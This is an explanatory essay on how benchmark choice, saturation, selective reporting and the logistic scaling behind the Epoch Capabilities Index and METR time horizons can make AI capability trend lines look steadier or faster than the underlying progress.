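# How selection, reporting and optimization can make AI capability trends look smooth

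## What a capability trend line is and where selection enters it

A capability trend line is a line or curve drawn through the test results of artificial intelligence (AI) models on a chart of ability against release date. Most of the models are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software or, as "agents", carry out longer tasks on a computer. Forecasters extend these lines to estimate when AI will reach a given level of skill, and other people use them to see quickly how fast the field is moving.

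Many of the lines are surprisingly regular, straight or gently curved over years. Some of that regularity may come from the models, and some may come from the chart makers' decisions about which tests to count, which models to run, which results to print and what shape of line to draw. The finished line can look the same either way, so it helps to examine those decisions.

### The choices behind one dot

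In October 2024, Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects AI tests, gave it GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Random guessing scores 25%. Claude averaged 55% over 16 runs, so its dot on Epoch's chart is at October 2024 and 55%.

People choose the questions used to measure AI capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. Epoch AI started with two, GPQA Diamond and a set of mathematics problems called MATH Level 5, because both were convenient to run, other researchers often used them, and neither was yet saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. When MATH Level 5 approached saturation, Epoch added harder mathematics problems. GPQA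 Diamond has since approached saturation too. LLM Reference, a site that tracks such scores, listed a top result of 96.4% in autumn 2026. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, each worth about half a percentage point, so a better model could answer only about seven more correctly.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, rated 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. That count is uncertain for two reasons. First, their index measures how close together the top five models score, relative to the noise in the scores, and models can also cluster well below the ceiling, which the paper calls stagnation. Second, the index treats a test of 198 questions as if it had only 14, so that very large tests don't dominate. When they used the real number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same rating on the five-level scale, though the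 ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed. They also note that saturation can be good news, because it may mean that models have mastered the task.

The choice of tasks affects the shape of a curve long before models approach the benchmark's maximum score. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, gives the example of FrontierMath, a collection of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A 20-point jump means the new model solved 60 more problems, but nobody can tell from the score whether it is much better at mathematics or picked up one skill that unlocked 60 similar problems. If a designer includes many tasks of similar difficulty, the curve will jump when models become able to solve them.

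Selection also enters through the choice of models. Epoch AI runs the leading releases from the main companies first, because its top priority is to follow the best performance available, and it cannot run models that companies keep for internal use. Many charts narrow the sample further to frontier models, meaning those at or near the best measured performance when released. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) rates OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and the company's earlier o1 at 2.28, so a line through record-setters skips GPT-4.5. This selection is reasonable for tracking how good the best model is, but measuring how fast models in general improve requires a different sample.

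The third decision is which result to publish. Anthropic had reported 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, ten points above Epoch AI's figure. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in evaluation settings, such as prompt wording, but could not identify the exact cause. A gap that large seems unusual. Epoch later compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own for one strong model from each of eight developers and found no statistically significant difference. For GPT-5, the published score was 85.7% and Epoch's was 84.5%. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers. Six of those seven were higher than Epoch's, but the average excess across all seven was about one point, far too little to change the shape of a trend line that rises by tens of points. The comparison does not show how often developers run a test and publish nothing.

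The last parts of a trend line are the curve and the axis it is drawn on. Equal distances represent equal additions on an ordinary axis (1, 2, 3, 4) and equal multiplications on a logarithmic axis (1, 2, 4, 8). A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis. If y = y₀ · 2^(t/T), then log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/T, which is a straight line in t with slope 1/T, where T is the doubling time. For example, a quantity that grows from 1 to 8 in 18 months has doubled three times, so its doubling time is six months.

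A logarithmic axis also makes wide uncertainty look narrow. One widely shared logarithmic chart plots AI models' time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Understanding AI noted that the chart put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans nearly four doublings.

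Analysts often report how well a curve fits as R-squared, the share of the variation in the points that the curve accounts for. It is 1 when the curve passes through every point and 0 when the curve does no better than a flat line at the average. R-squared can be high even when the curve has the wrong shape. For example, a straight line fitted to 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 has an R-squared of 0.96, although those numbers rise by more each time.

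### Putting different tests on one scale

AI models eventually score near the maximum on benchmarks, so a chart that covers many years has to combine several of them. The usual way is to estimate each model's latent capability, an unobserved quantity inferred from many scores. The standard tool is the item response model, which comes from human testing and estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the test items from the same table of results. A formula converts each gap between ability and difficulty into a chance of success, and the analyst searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the observed scores.

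Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, treat each whole benchmark as one item and write

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates models. The symbol σ stands for the logistic curve, the S-shaped function 1/(1+e^-x). With a slope of 1, a model level with the benchmark scores 50%, a model one unit above it scores 73%, and one two units above scores 88%. So a model that scores 88% on a benchmark of difficulty 0 has a latent capability of 2. The gain from the first unit is 23 points and the gain from the second is 15, which is how the method allows for the squeeze near the ceiling. It works only if models share enough benchmarks to link the scales, and Ho and colleagues drop any model with three results or fewer.

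### Order and amount

How to read the vertical axis of such a chart depends on whether its scale is ordinal or interval, a distinction Stevens (1946) drew in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. An ordinal scale gives only order. On the mineral hardness scale, Stevens's example, a harder mineral gets a higher number, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps mean equal amounts. By Stevens's test, a scale that still serves its purpose after someone squares all its values is not an interval scale.

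Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 20, 30 and 40. The gains are equal, so progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 400, 900 and 1,600, with gains of 500 and 700, so progress appears to accelerate. Taking their square roots gives gains of about 1.0 and 0.85, so progress appears to slow. All three versions put the models in the same order. If only that order is meaningful, "steady", "accelerating" and "slowing" describe the models equally well. Choosing between them requires showing that equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of the thing measured.

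In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, Bond and Lang (2012) rescaled American children's reading scores without changing any child's rank, and found that the trend in the Black-White gap depended on the scale. On some scales the gap did not grow from kindergarten to third grade, and on others it grew twice as much as on the published scale. The size of the gap in third grade varied much less, from 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations.

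Epoch AI's capabilities index estimates latent capability with the method of Ho and colleagues. Epoch treats the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The objection, which *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) traces to work by Lord in 1975, is that any order-preserving change to the estimated abilities gives an equally valid model. One can stretch the top of the ability scale, bend the S-shaped curve to match, and predict exactly the same scores. The equal steps therefore come from the decision to use a logistic curve. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark data about as well as the logistic curve (R-squared of 0.868 against 0.864). It also says that swapping one such curve for another leaves the broad picture much the same,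 but that the problem is worse if different benchmarks need curves of different shapes, because then the data determine only the order of the abilities.

Measures with natural units from outside AI, such as hours of human work or an agent's profits, might help, and Lizka is less concerned about them. Hours are an interval scale, but they measure time. METR estimates time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. The y-axis essay argues that if equal minutes were equal amounts of capability, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything in AI up to and including Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. This seems right, though "the time horizon doubles every so many months" is still a good claim about hours, as long as no one reads it as a claim about how fast capability grows.

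### Improvement, steadiness and continuation

An artifact here is a feature of a trend that comes from how someone measured, selected or fitted the data, and that would appear even if capability had moved differently. The flat top of the GPQA Diamond curve is an artifact because scores cannot pass 100%, however fast the models improve. That ceiling cannot explain the earlier rise of 41 points in Epoch's own runs, from 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 to 96.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Leaked questions could explain part of it, and Epoch warns that benchmark questions may have been in the models' training data. Showing that one feature of a line is an artifact does not show that the rest of the line is. It also requires evidence that a procedure actually produced the feature, not just that it could have.

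People who cite a trend line often claim that models improved, that they improved at a steady rate, and that the rate will continue. Each claim needs different evidence.

Ranking models by capability is enough to show whether they have improved over time. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.880 between capability and release date across 757 models. A rank correlation compares only the two orderings, and it would be 1 if every model beat all the models released before it. The paper notes that almost any competent measure of capability would pass this check, so it is a weak test of the paper's particular scale. But this also means that the finding of improvement does not seem to depend on the choice of scale.

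A trend line can show steady progress only if it uses an interval scale and the selection of tests, models and results stays comparable from one end to the other. If a chart took its first GPQA Diamond score from Anthropic's announcement and its last from Epoch's runs, the gain would shrink from 41 points to 31 and the slope would fall by a quarter, even though the models had improved by the same amount.

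The claim that a trend will continue requires all of that, plus some reason to think that whatever drove the trend will keep driving it. Ho and colleagues extend their line to October 2028 but acknowledge that the forecast does not account for those drivers. Selection can therefore undermine the claims about steadiness and continuation without undermining the claim of improvement.

Four kinds of selection matter most for the charts in common use. When testers replace a benchmark with a harder one as scores near the maximum, the chart keeps the steep middle of each curve but omits the flat end. When analysts plot only frontier models, the line can hardly ever fall, because they leave out disappointing releases. When developers optimize for a particular metric, the score can rise faster than the ability it is supposed to measure. And when designers build a suite of tasks to span a range of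 difficulty, the spacing of the tasks helps determine whether progress looks smooth.

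## Charts of successive benchmarks that each fill up

A familiar chart of AI progress has one curve per benchmark. Each curve starts low and climbs to human level or beyond, and new curves begin as old ones flatten. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford HAI, includes a version with eleven curves that covers 2012 to 2025. The benchmarks range from ImageNet, which tests whether a model can recognise what is in a photograph, to OSWorld, in which agents carry out tasks on a computer.

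The height of each curve is the best model's score that year divided by a human score on the same test. Human experts scored 81.2% on GPQA Diamond, so the 93% that models reached in 2025 is plotted as about 115%, and a perfect score would be 123%. On a test where people score 95%, a perfect score would be only 105%. So how far a curve rises above the human line depends partly on how well people do, and a curve can cross that line well before the benchmark is saturated.

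The chart is good evidence that models improved at each of the eleven tasks, but much weaker evidence of how steadily or quickly they improved, because people decide when each curve starts and stops.

### The life of a benchmark

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) describes how benchmarks are usually replaced. Researchers create a benchmark on which current models score below 50%. Scores climb and then level off, often at 90–95%. Researchers then attribute the remaining mistakes to faulty questions and move on to a harder benchmark. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks saturate in one to three years.

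Epoch AI's data on three mathematics benchmarks show a harder test replacing one that had filled up. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The data include models released up to September 2025, but the newest model with a GSM8K score came out in September 2024. By then, the leading models could be told apart by their scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a harder test modelled on a US high-school mathematics competition. GPT-5 scored 91% on that test in August 2025, and 27% on the still harder FrontierMath.

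Epoch AI's data also include old models' scores on the newer test, which is useful because they reveal the start of the curve:

| Release date and model | Best OTIS Mock AIME score so far | ln(p/(1−p)) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023, GPT-4 | 1% | −4.6 |
| July 2024, Llama 3.1-405B | 10% | −2.2 |
| September 2024, o1-mini | 47% | −0.1 |
| August 2025, GPT-5 | 91% | 2.3 |

The best score rose 9 points in the first 16 months and 37 points in the next two months. A chart that included this benchmark only once the best score reached 20% would begin in September 2024 and leave out the slow start.

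The last column inverts the logistic curve to convert each score p into a gap between capability and difficulty. The gains are then 2.4, 2.1 and 2.4 units. The two-month jump still looks like a burst on this scale, but progress over the first sixteen months was about the same as over the last eleven. Most of the apparent slowness in the early months came from the flat bottom of the S-curve. The first gain is uncertain because any score from 0.5% to 1.5% would be rounded to 1%, but it was at least 1.9 units.

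### What the reporting window hides

The middle of a logistic curve is almost straight. Between scores of 20% and 80%, the curve stays within 1.7 percentage points of the straight line joining those two scores. If capability grows steadily and a publisher reports a benchmark only over that stretch, the reported scores will be close to a straight line.

The bends are outside the window, where the same gain in capability moves the score less. Going from 95% to 99% takes as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 84%. On a chart, the rise from 95% to 99% looks trivial, and researchers who drop the benchmark at 95% never record it.

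Wrong answer keys can also flatten the top of a curve. Vendrow and colleagues checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks by giving each question to several strong models and inspecting every question that at least one model got wrong. Of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one more. That is 9%, although they give 5% in their introduction. The 9% is a lower bound, because their method misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the key.

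For most of the fifteen benchmarks, more than half of the models' failures came from faulty questions. But the models also made real mistakes, and most of those tested could not work out what "it" refers to in a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink". So when a curve levels off at 95%, the remaining 5% may include both faulty questions and real mistakes, which the score alone doesn't separate.

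Bad questions can also change the ranking of the best models. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before researchers cleaned up the questions, and second afterwards. The paper also reports faults in the automatic grading, which in one case accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

Stanford HAI gives a much higher error rate for GSM8K, 42%, which seems to be a misreading of Truong and colleagues. They used statistics to pick the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark, and experts then confirmed up to 84% of those as invalid. Since 84% of 50 is 42, the "42%" is probably a count of the invalid questions among those 50. For GSM8K as a whole, the annotations that Truong and colleagues started from mark 88 of 997 questions as invalid, again about 9%.

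### Three histories that look alike

The shape of such a chart reveals little about the path of progress, as a small example shows. Suppose that score = σ(C − D), where σ is the logistic function. Testers launch a benchmark when the best model scores 10% on it and retire it at 90%, launching the next one at the same moment. The score is 10% when C − D is about −2.2 and 90% when it is about +2.2, so each benchmark covers 4.39 units of capability (exactly 2 ln 9).

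Now let C rise from 0 to 9 over nine years in three different ways.

| Path of capability | First benchmark retired | Second benchmark retired | Life of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, C = t | year 4.4 | year 8.8 | 4.4 years |
| Slowing, C = 3√t | year 2.1 | year 8.6 | 6.4 years |
| Accelerating, C = t²/9 | year 6.3 | year 8.9 | 2.6 years |

All three paths produce two curves that climb from 10% to 90% and a third that has just reached 12% in year nine. Each curve starts and ends at the same scores on every path, even though capability on the slowing path rises by 3 units in the first year and by only 0.5 in the ninth. The pace can be read only from the dates, which determine how stretched or squeezed the curves are along the time axis.

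The dates are reliable only if the benchmarks cover equal ranges of capability. If the second benchmark's slope were five times as steep on the same slowing path, it would cover 0.88 units instead of 4.39. It would then fill up in 0.9 years, less than half as long as the first one took, and an observer would wrongly conclude that progress was speeding up.

How long a benchmark takes to fill up also depends on its starting score. Akhtar and colleagues list the best score in the paper that introduced each benchmark, which was 6.9% for MATH in 2021 and 38.8% for GPQA in 2023. If progress were steady and the two benchmarks had equal slopes, MATH would take 1.8 times as long to reach 90% because it started lower. Adjusting for the 25% that guessing earns on GPQA reduces the ratio to about 1.4.

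The S-curves in this example come entirely from the tests. Real technologies may also arrive in waves, but a chart like this would show a chain of S-curves even if they didn't.

### Which benchmarks fill up

Akhtar and colleagues, whose count of 29 highly saturated benchmarks out of 60 appeared earlier, also tested which kinds of benchmark saturate. Their index, which compares the spread of the top five scores with the noise in them, is

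S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, the typical gap that chance alone would produce. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. With a gap of 1.0 point and an assumed standard error of 3.4 points, R is 0.30 and S is 0.92, which is classed as very high saturation. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the gap was 11.4 points and S is 0.22.

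The MATH-500 result depends heavily on the reduced number of questions used in the formula. With all 500 questions counted, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index, S, would fall to 0.14, in the "low" band, although most people would call a benchmark nearly full when five models score above 98% on it. The index is better read as a measure of whether a benchmark can still rank the leading models. LiveBench's index is 0.99, higher than the value reported for MATH-500, even though its top score was only about 79%.

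The study found similar levels of saturation in private and public benchmarks, although many people expect private ones to stay useful for longer because developers can't train on their questions. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a real benefit. Multiple-choice benchmarks resisted saturation about as well as those with open-ended answers. English-only benchmarks looked more saturated than multilingual ones, but the multilingual ones were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

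When Akhtar and colleagues fitted all the factors together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. The effect of question count is partly built into the index, because the standard error they assume shrinks as a benchmark grows. A benchmark with 16 times as many questions as another but identical scores has an R twice as large, which alone would lower an index of 0.77 to 0.35. The age effect is modest. They rated 42.9% of benchmarks from the past two years as saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant.

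### Whether benchmarks now fill up faster

Stanford HAI writes that evaluations meant to stay challenging for years now saturate in months. GPQA is a better example of this than the one Stanford HAI gives, Humanity's Last Exam, where the best score rose from under 10% to 38.3% in a year but remained far from saturation. When GPQA came out in November 2023, its best score was 38.8%. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on the Diamond set, passing the human experts.

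Some benchmarks fill up quickly. To show that benchmarks now fill up faster than they used to, researchers need a fair sample of old and new ones, including those that models never solved and those that were abandoned.

The eleven-curve chart isn't that sample, because it leaves out several tests described in the same chapter on which AI was doing much worse in early 2026. The best model on ClockBench read 50.6% of analogue clocks correctly, against 90.1% for people, which would put the model at 56% on the chart's scale. On Video-MMMU, which tests learning from educational videos, the best model scored 66% and people 74.4%. Robots completed only 12% of household tasks. Some of these tests may be missing because a chart of yearly records needs several years of results and a human score. Not all the missing tests are hard for models. The best system scored 84.6% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.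 Still, adding the missing tests would make the chart much less uniform.

Many benchmarks may never make it onto any chart. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision, with data running to mid-2021. Only 51% had results from three or more dates. The study then grouped by shape the 1,079 score histories, from 654 benchmarks, that were long enough to study. Of these, 460 resembled continuous growth, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat before a late jump.

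Ott and colleagues estimated that the repository they used contained only about a third of record-setting results. They also rescaled each benchmark's history to run from its lowest value to its highest, so a benchmark stuck at 40% looks as full as one stuck at 99%. A flat stretch could mean that models had reached the ceiling, that the technology had stalled, or that researchers had lost interest.

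The study is still useful as history. Ott and colleagues had already reported in 2022 that many benchmarks quickly approached saturation, especially in the years just before, so the impression that benchmarks have only just started to saturate quickly is at least several years old.

There is also a statistical reason this impression would keep coming back. Suppose that researchers release ten benchmarks every year, and that in every batch one lasts one year before models solve it, one lasts two years, and so on up to ten, so the pace never changes. An analyst averages the lives of the solved benchmarks in each batch. The average is 5.5 years for a ten-year-old batch, 2.5 years for a four-year-old batch and 1.5 years for a two-year-old batch. The recent benchmarks seem to fall faster because the durable ones in each young batch are still unsolved and are therefore left out of the average.

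An analyst can avoid this by comparing batches at the same age. For each launch year, the analyst would calculate the share of all benchmarks, including unsolved and abandoned ones, on which scores passed 90% within, say, two years. Running a current model on an abandoned benchmark would show whether it was too hard or just unpopular. The batches would also need similar starting scores and ranges of difficulty, for the reasons in the three-path example.

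The closest thing to such a comparison here is the finding by Akhtar and colleagues that 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old were already saturated. This is some evidence for the claim, because the figure would probably be lower if benchmarks typically lasted many years. But their index also counts young benchmarks as saturated when models cluster at low scores. They also kept only benchmarks with reasonably current leaderboards, so old ones that filled up and disappeared may be missing, which would make old benchmarks look more durable than they were. Some kinds of benchmark, such as mathematics and science questions, have probably filled up unusually fast since 2024, but it is still unclear whether the typical benchmark has a shorter life than it did in 2018.

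Developers' announcements affect which benchmarks people see. Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 model reports published between January 2022 and November 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers, and found 190 different benchmarks. They included a benchmark from this list only if it appeared in at least five reports, which excluded most tests that developers used once or twice. Vendrow and colleagues note that some releases of leading models left out GSM8K after people raised concerns that it was saturated. This is consistent with GSM8K's disappearance from Epoch AI's data after September 2024.

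In that case the reason for dropping the benchmark was fairly clear. In general, a benchmark could be missing from a report because it was full or because the new model did badly on it.

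## The Epoch Capabilities Index and its straight line

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines each AI model's benchmark results into a single estimated score, so progress can still be tracked after models reach near-maximum scores on individual benchmarks. Since late 2024, the best models' scores have risen along a nearly straight line, at a pace Epoch AI estimates is more than twice the earlier one. The straightness and the faster pace may come partly from the models and partly from how the index combines benchmarks.

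### How the index joins benchmarks

The method comes from Ho and colleagues. It starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and it uses the logistic formula introduced earlier:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

The letters m and b label the model and the benchmark, and C, D and α again stand for capability, difficulty and slope. The analyst knows only the scores, and most pairs of model and benchmark have none. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs.

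The index can compare models that took different tests because other models took several tests. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. Model A took only the easier test and scored 50%, so its capability is 0. Model B scored 88% on the easier test, which puts its capability at 2, and 27% on the harder test, which puts it one unit below that test's difficulty. Model B's two scores therefore put the harder test's difficulty at 3. Model C took only the harder test and scored 73%, which puts it one unit above that test's difficulty, at 4.

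The slopes are also unknown, and different connecting models imply slightly different answers, so a computer adjusts all the numbers together. Ho and colleagues start every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then search for the values that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed scores (least squares). They add a small ridge penalty, which grows with the squares of the estimated numbers, to keep those numbers from becoming extreme. The fit estimates 253 numbers from about five times as many scores.

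The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, released about 14 months later, scores 150. The 20-point rise between those two models is therefore true by definition. A figure such as "14 points a year" means little alone, but the ratio between two rates doesn't depend on these choices.

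The index has grown since the paper, to 41 benchmarks by mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The data Epoch AI used in September 2026 have scores for 230 models. The equation is the same, but Epoch AI now fits it with a Bayesian method instead of least squares, according to its *Methodology*. The Bayesian fit produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

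### A straight line without dates

Ho and colleagues did not use release dates in the fit. When they plotted the capabilities of record-setting models against release date, the points lay close to a straight line that rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 points a year on the public scale.

This rules out one kind of artifact, in which a statistical method makes an uneven history look smooth by pulling each month's estimate towards its neighbours. If someone shuffled the release dates, every capability estimate would stay the same, but the line would disappear.

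When Ho and colleagues refitted the index on 100 random selections of benchmarks, the median rate was 0.54, close to the original 0.55, and 95% of the rates were between 0.43 and 0.64. They also compared capability estimates from two sets of recent benchmarks, those for which leading developers had published results and those for which they hadn't. Estimates from the published set were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two to three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

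Dates can still affect the index through the benchmarks. People set a test's difficulty by looking at the models available at the time, and Ho and colleagues estimate that benchmark difficulty has risen alongside model capability. Epoch AI also looks for benchmarks that are not yet saturated. A new model needs four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, so the index can continue only if harder tests keep appearing as models improve. The line also runs only through models that set a record, which is a separate kind of selection.

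The index also depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double the weight the fit gives its questions, even though the models' answers were unchanged.

### The change of pace in 2024

The data also fit a line with one change in slope. When Ho and colleagues fitted such a line, the best fit put the change in April 2024, with the slope increasing by slightly less than the doubling they had chosen as their threshold for an acceleration. However, their method often detected accelerations that weren't there when tested on synthetic data. Epoch AI later extended the data back to December 2021 and found a similar change, but warned that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

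The most recent analysis separates reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, from other models. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI fits one line to 13 record-setting reasoning models and another to 10 record-setting non-reasoning models. The reasoning line was already almost 5 points higher on the day o1-mini came out, so the estimated change includes a jump as well as a steeper slope.

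| Analysis | Earlier pace per year | Later pace per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, break in April 2024 | 0.352 units | 0.689 units | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, longer data, break in April 2024 | 8 points | 15 points | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI, older kind against reasoning models | 6 points | 14 points | 2.3 |
| Overall record-setters, divided at Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 points | 16.5 points | 5.5 |

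The last row is calculated from Epoch's September 2026 scores. It differs so much from the row above because Epoch's line for the older kind of model continues to GPT-4.5, which was well behind the best reasoning models when it came out. Among models that set an overall record, the index rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and then to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The pace before June 2024 is poorly known, since GPT-4's 90% interval of 121 to 130 could alone put it anywhere from zero to 7 points a year.

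A single straight line fitted to all 18 of those record-setting models still has an R-squared of 0.94, so the index can look very straight even though the measured pace changed several-fold.

The newest models are roughly on the line for reasoning models. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first. Epoch's September line gives 167 for that week, with a 90% interval of 164 to 173. Small differences from the line mean little, partly because Epoch re-estimates every model's score whenever new results arrive.

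### Benchmarks that follow the models

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the index can't support claims about steady or accelerating progress.

Part of the objection is the earlier point about the choice of the logistic curve, which Lewis considers fairly minor. The index values have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of the index. But the relationship between two quantities can curve a lot and still give a correlation of 0.97. The whole numbers from 1 to 200, for example, have that correlation with their squares, even though the squares grow faster and faster.

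Rank would be a poor measure of progress because it depends on how companies time their releases. A company that released its improvements as a hundred small upgrades would raise the top rank by a hundred, but releasing the same improvements in one launch would raise it by only one. Lewis's main worry is that the index depends in a similar way on the people who make benchmarks.

Between scores of 10% and 90%, a benchmark with slope α covers 4.39/α units of capability, so a steeper benchmark covers less. Suppose one benchmark is released each year, with slopes of 0.5, 1 and then 2, and the best model climbs from 10% to 90% on each benchmark within its year. The scores look identical in all three years, but capability rises by 8.8 units in the first year, 4.4 in the second and 2.2 in the third. If the benchmarks came out in the opposite order, the scores would look the same even though capability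 growth was accelerating.

Benchmark makers could do all this unintentionally. They want tests that separate the current models, and if those models are closer in capability than before, a narrower test may separate them better.

The index guards against this by estimating each test's slope instead of assuming that the slopes are equal. Two models that scored 10% and 90% on the test with a slope of 2 are only 2.2 units apart, so they should score about 37% and 63% on an equally difficult test with a slope of 0.5. If they were 8.8 units apart, they would score 10% and 90% on the second test. We can therefore tell which test covers a narrower range of capability by comparing the scores of models that took both.

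But this works only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and how far it is stretched. On a logistic curve, going from 27% to 50% takes the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%. The index applies that rule to every benchmark, including science questions, visual puzzles and programming tasks. Lewis finds this dubious in principle and says the benchmarks' curves are only roughly S-shaped in practice. Without the rule, the scores determine only the order of the models.

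Ho and colleagues tried a hundred random selections of benchmarks, but such selections can't show whether changes in benchmark design affect the line's shape. If benchmark makers in general have been narrowing or widening their tests, a random half of those tests will follow the same pattern.

If progress were really a steady 6 points a year, and Epoch's change from 6 to 14 came from a distorted scale, correcting the distortion would mean shrinking the upper part of the scale by a factor of about 2.3. On a benchmark centred on the point where the shrinking starts, climbing from 50% to 73% would then take less than half as much added capability as climbing from 27% to 50%. Benchmarks entirely above that point would be 2.3 times as steep as the index currently estimates. Such large differences seem unlikely, but the scores may be too few and too noisy to rule them out. A smaller distortion,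 enough to make a 50% increase in the rate look like a doubling, would be much harder to detect.

### Whether two measures share one artifact

The strongest outside support for the spacing of the index comes from METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of a model's time horizon rises almost linearly with its estimated capability (R² = 0.85). Their 38 benchmarks did not include METR's task collection. Both measures also began rising faster in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that growth in time horizons accelerated by 40% from October of that year. Since the measures are built from different tests, the obvious explanation for their speeding up at about the same time is that the models began improving faster.

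Lewis suggests that the two measures might instead share an artifact. Many new benchmarks came out from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and other work that takes several steps of reasoning. Reasoning models, which were especially good at such work, arrived at roughly the same time, so adding the new benchmarks may have shifted the general scale towards their strengths. METR's task collection could have a similar break between very short tasks and longer ones with many steps. In both cases, the line would bend when testers started giving reasoning tests to reasoning models.

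A tilt toward mathematics or software engineering can noticeably change a model's position. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. That 6-point gap equals about five months of progress at the current pace.

As evidence for a tilt, Lewis reports that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older benchmarks. Without the ridge penalty, the ratio is about 2. But steep slopes don't inflate the index by themselves, because a given rise in score on a steeper benchmark counts as a smaller gain in capability. In an example from Epoch AI, going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, but only 13 on the steeper ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. At most, the steeper slopes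 are a sign that newer tests measure a somewhat different skill.

Lewis acknowledges a more mundane explanation. Most of the results come from fairly recent models, whose scores bunch near the top or bottom on tests that are far too easy or too hard for them. The fit may give those tests shallow slopes for that reason alone. The comparison also relies on an arbitrary cut-off date and on some release dates that Lewis had to look up, and Lewis calls the analysis far from conclusive.

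Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration in the general index, time horizons and an index built from mathematics benchmarks, but not in an index built from WeirdML. That fits Lewis's account, because WeirdML is a single test with a shallow slope and no seam. Epoch AI's explanation is that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and that companies have not focused their recent training on that kind of work. The WeirdML data also include only about a year of models from before the change, so the comparison could have missed a real acceleration.

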